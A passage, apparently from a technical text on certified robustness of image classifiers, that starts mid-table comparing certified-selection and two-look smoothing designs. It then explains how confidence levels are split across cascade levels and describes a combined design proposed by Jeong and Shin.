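| Certified selection | Whether the image gets a certificate | Votes for the selector and the robust network, plus one run of the accurate network | α/2 for each vote |
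| Two looks | The mask, and through it the noise in the second look | 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 12 | Not divided |

The two-look design needs only one confidence bound, because every sample runs through the whole pipeline and produces a single vote. The other designs combine separate votes and have to allow for an error in each. For an image that reaches the third level of the cascade, Jeong and Shin use α/3 per level. Since how far an image goes depends on the samples, using α/3 at every level from the start would be safer.

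Jeong and Shin point out that these designs could also be combined, with a cascade serving as the robust network in a certified selection. Images that the selector sends to the cascade would keep their cascade radius up to the distance at which the selector's choice might change, and the rest would go to the accurate network. Jeong and Shin report no results for this combination.
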